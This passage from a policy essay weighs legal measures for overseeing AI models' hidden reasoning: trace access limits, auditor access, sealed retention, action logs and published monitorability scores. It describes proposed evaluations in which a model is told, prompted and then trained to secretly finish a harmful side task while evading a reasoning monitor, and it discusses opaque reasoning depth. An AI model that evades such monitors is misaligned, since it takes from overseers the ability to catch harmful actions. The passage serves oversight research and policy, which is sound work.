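Every objection to requiring inspectable reasoning applies in full to publishing it, and recent proposals generally ask for something narrower. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in Congress in March 2026, would require developers to publish information about how they train, evaluate and monitor certain large models, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. This information would describe a model in general, not what it wrote in a particular case.

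The Social Science Research Council's proposal for critical applications is the clearest call for deployer access. A narrower version would let any deployer request the traces behind disputed transactions, up to a monthly limit. With a limit of 50 a month, one account would need more than 16 years to collect 10,000 traces, roughly the number at which Anthropic begins to consider distillation successful. But the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described could have requested 1.2 million traces in one month. The limit would work only if providers also verified their customers' identities.

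#### Confidential access for auditors

Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw traces to "qualified third parties", which include governments, accredited researchers, evaluators working inside the companies, and independent verification organisations. Developers would also provide relevant details of the model's architecture, so that an auditor could check whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) discuss secure access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security institute.

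Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI. Fortune reported that this level involves limited access and resembles the outside testing that companies already allow. A law that required only "an independent audit" might therefore change little, because the company could still decide whether the auditor saw any traces.

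Legislators have started to require audits. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes the annual independent audit required by Illinois's new AI safety law, SB 315. Virginia has enacted a measure on independent verification organisations, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would also let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). All of these measures come closest to confidential auditor access. How much they help with overseeing hidden reasoning will depend on whether auditors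 are allowed to inspect raw traces.

#### Sealed retention

Sealed retention would preserve the raw trace for a fixed period, but nobody would read it unless a serious incident occurred. A regulator or court would then release the relevant traces to investigators. This would fill a gap that LaRoche identifies in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require companies to report certain incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation should follow. It would also be consistent with LawAI's call for powers to investigate and with the recommendation by Singer and colleagues that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

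Storing reasoning traces would be cheap. At about four bytes per token, a 12,000-token trace takes up 48 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in 48 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Keeping the traces secure and deciding who could open them would cost more.

Deployers already store encrypted reasoning blocks, and the law could require them to keep the blocks and require providers to keep the keys. An investigator with the right key could then decrypt the deployer's copy instead of relying on a transcript that the provider had prepared after the incident. The investigator would still have to trust that the provider had encrypted the real trace.

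This duty's usefulness would depend heavily on what counts as an incident. If only deaths or catastrophes counted, the trace behind the refused loan would stay sealed until the company deleted it. A broader definition would help more people but expose more private data. Sealed traces would not warn anyone before an incident, though a company might take more care if it knew an investigator could read them later.

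#### Tamper-evident action logs

Requiring companies to keep reliable action logs would not expose the model's hidden reasoning, so the concerns about distillation and tidied traces would mostly not apply. The logs would still contain private data, and a company might regard its tools and instructions as trade secrets. The best support for this requirement comes from Taylor and colleagues' May 2026 report on the loss of oversight, which treats monitoring actions as a minimum requirement for oversight but not sufficient on its own.

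Auditors would also need a second record, kept outside the agent's software, to check the log against. For the agent that pays suppliers, they could use the bank's payment records. An agent that works mostly on its developer's own machines would need a separate recorder, which the law would have to specify.

#### Published monitorability scores

The most widely supported proposal is for developers to publish scores showing how well a monitor can read their models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, Delaney and colleagues, and Davies and Bearman all recommend this. Korbak and colleagues also want developers to use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the scores fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version. These are mostly recommendations to companies rather than draft laws, though Delaney and colleagues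 want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance in case they later need a law.

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish with their own list of five indicators. All three companies fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four:

- access for third parties, with details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
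- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.

The companies define and test these things differently, so a reader cannot use the results to rank their models. Davies and Bearman still avoid prescribing particular tests, partly because a developer could train a model to do well on a fixed one. The drawback is that companies are harder to compare without a common test.

Redwood Research proposes measuring a model's design as well as its behaviour. The design measure is "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an intermediate step that people can interpret. A looped model that runs more steps before writing each token would have a greater depth. Companies could report their model's depth as a multiple of a published open-weight model's, so that outsiders could follow the trend without seeing the design.

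The reports would also cover unreleased models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also test whether a model could secretly complete a harmful side task while a monitor read its reasoning. They would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then try better prompts, and finally train it to evade the monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed, perhaps every six months.

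Redwood suggests that outside experts could verify the reported depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This would keep more of the design secret, but it relies on employees speaking freely to outsiders, which the dismissals at OpenAI in October may have made them less willing to do.
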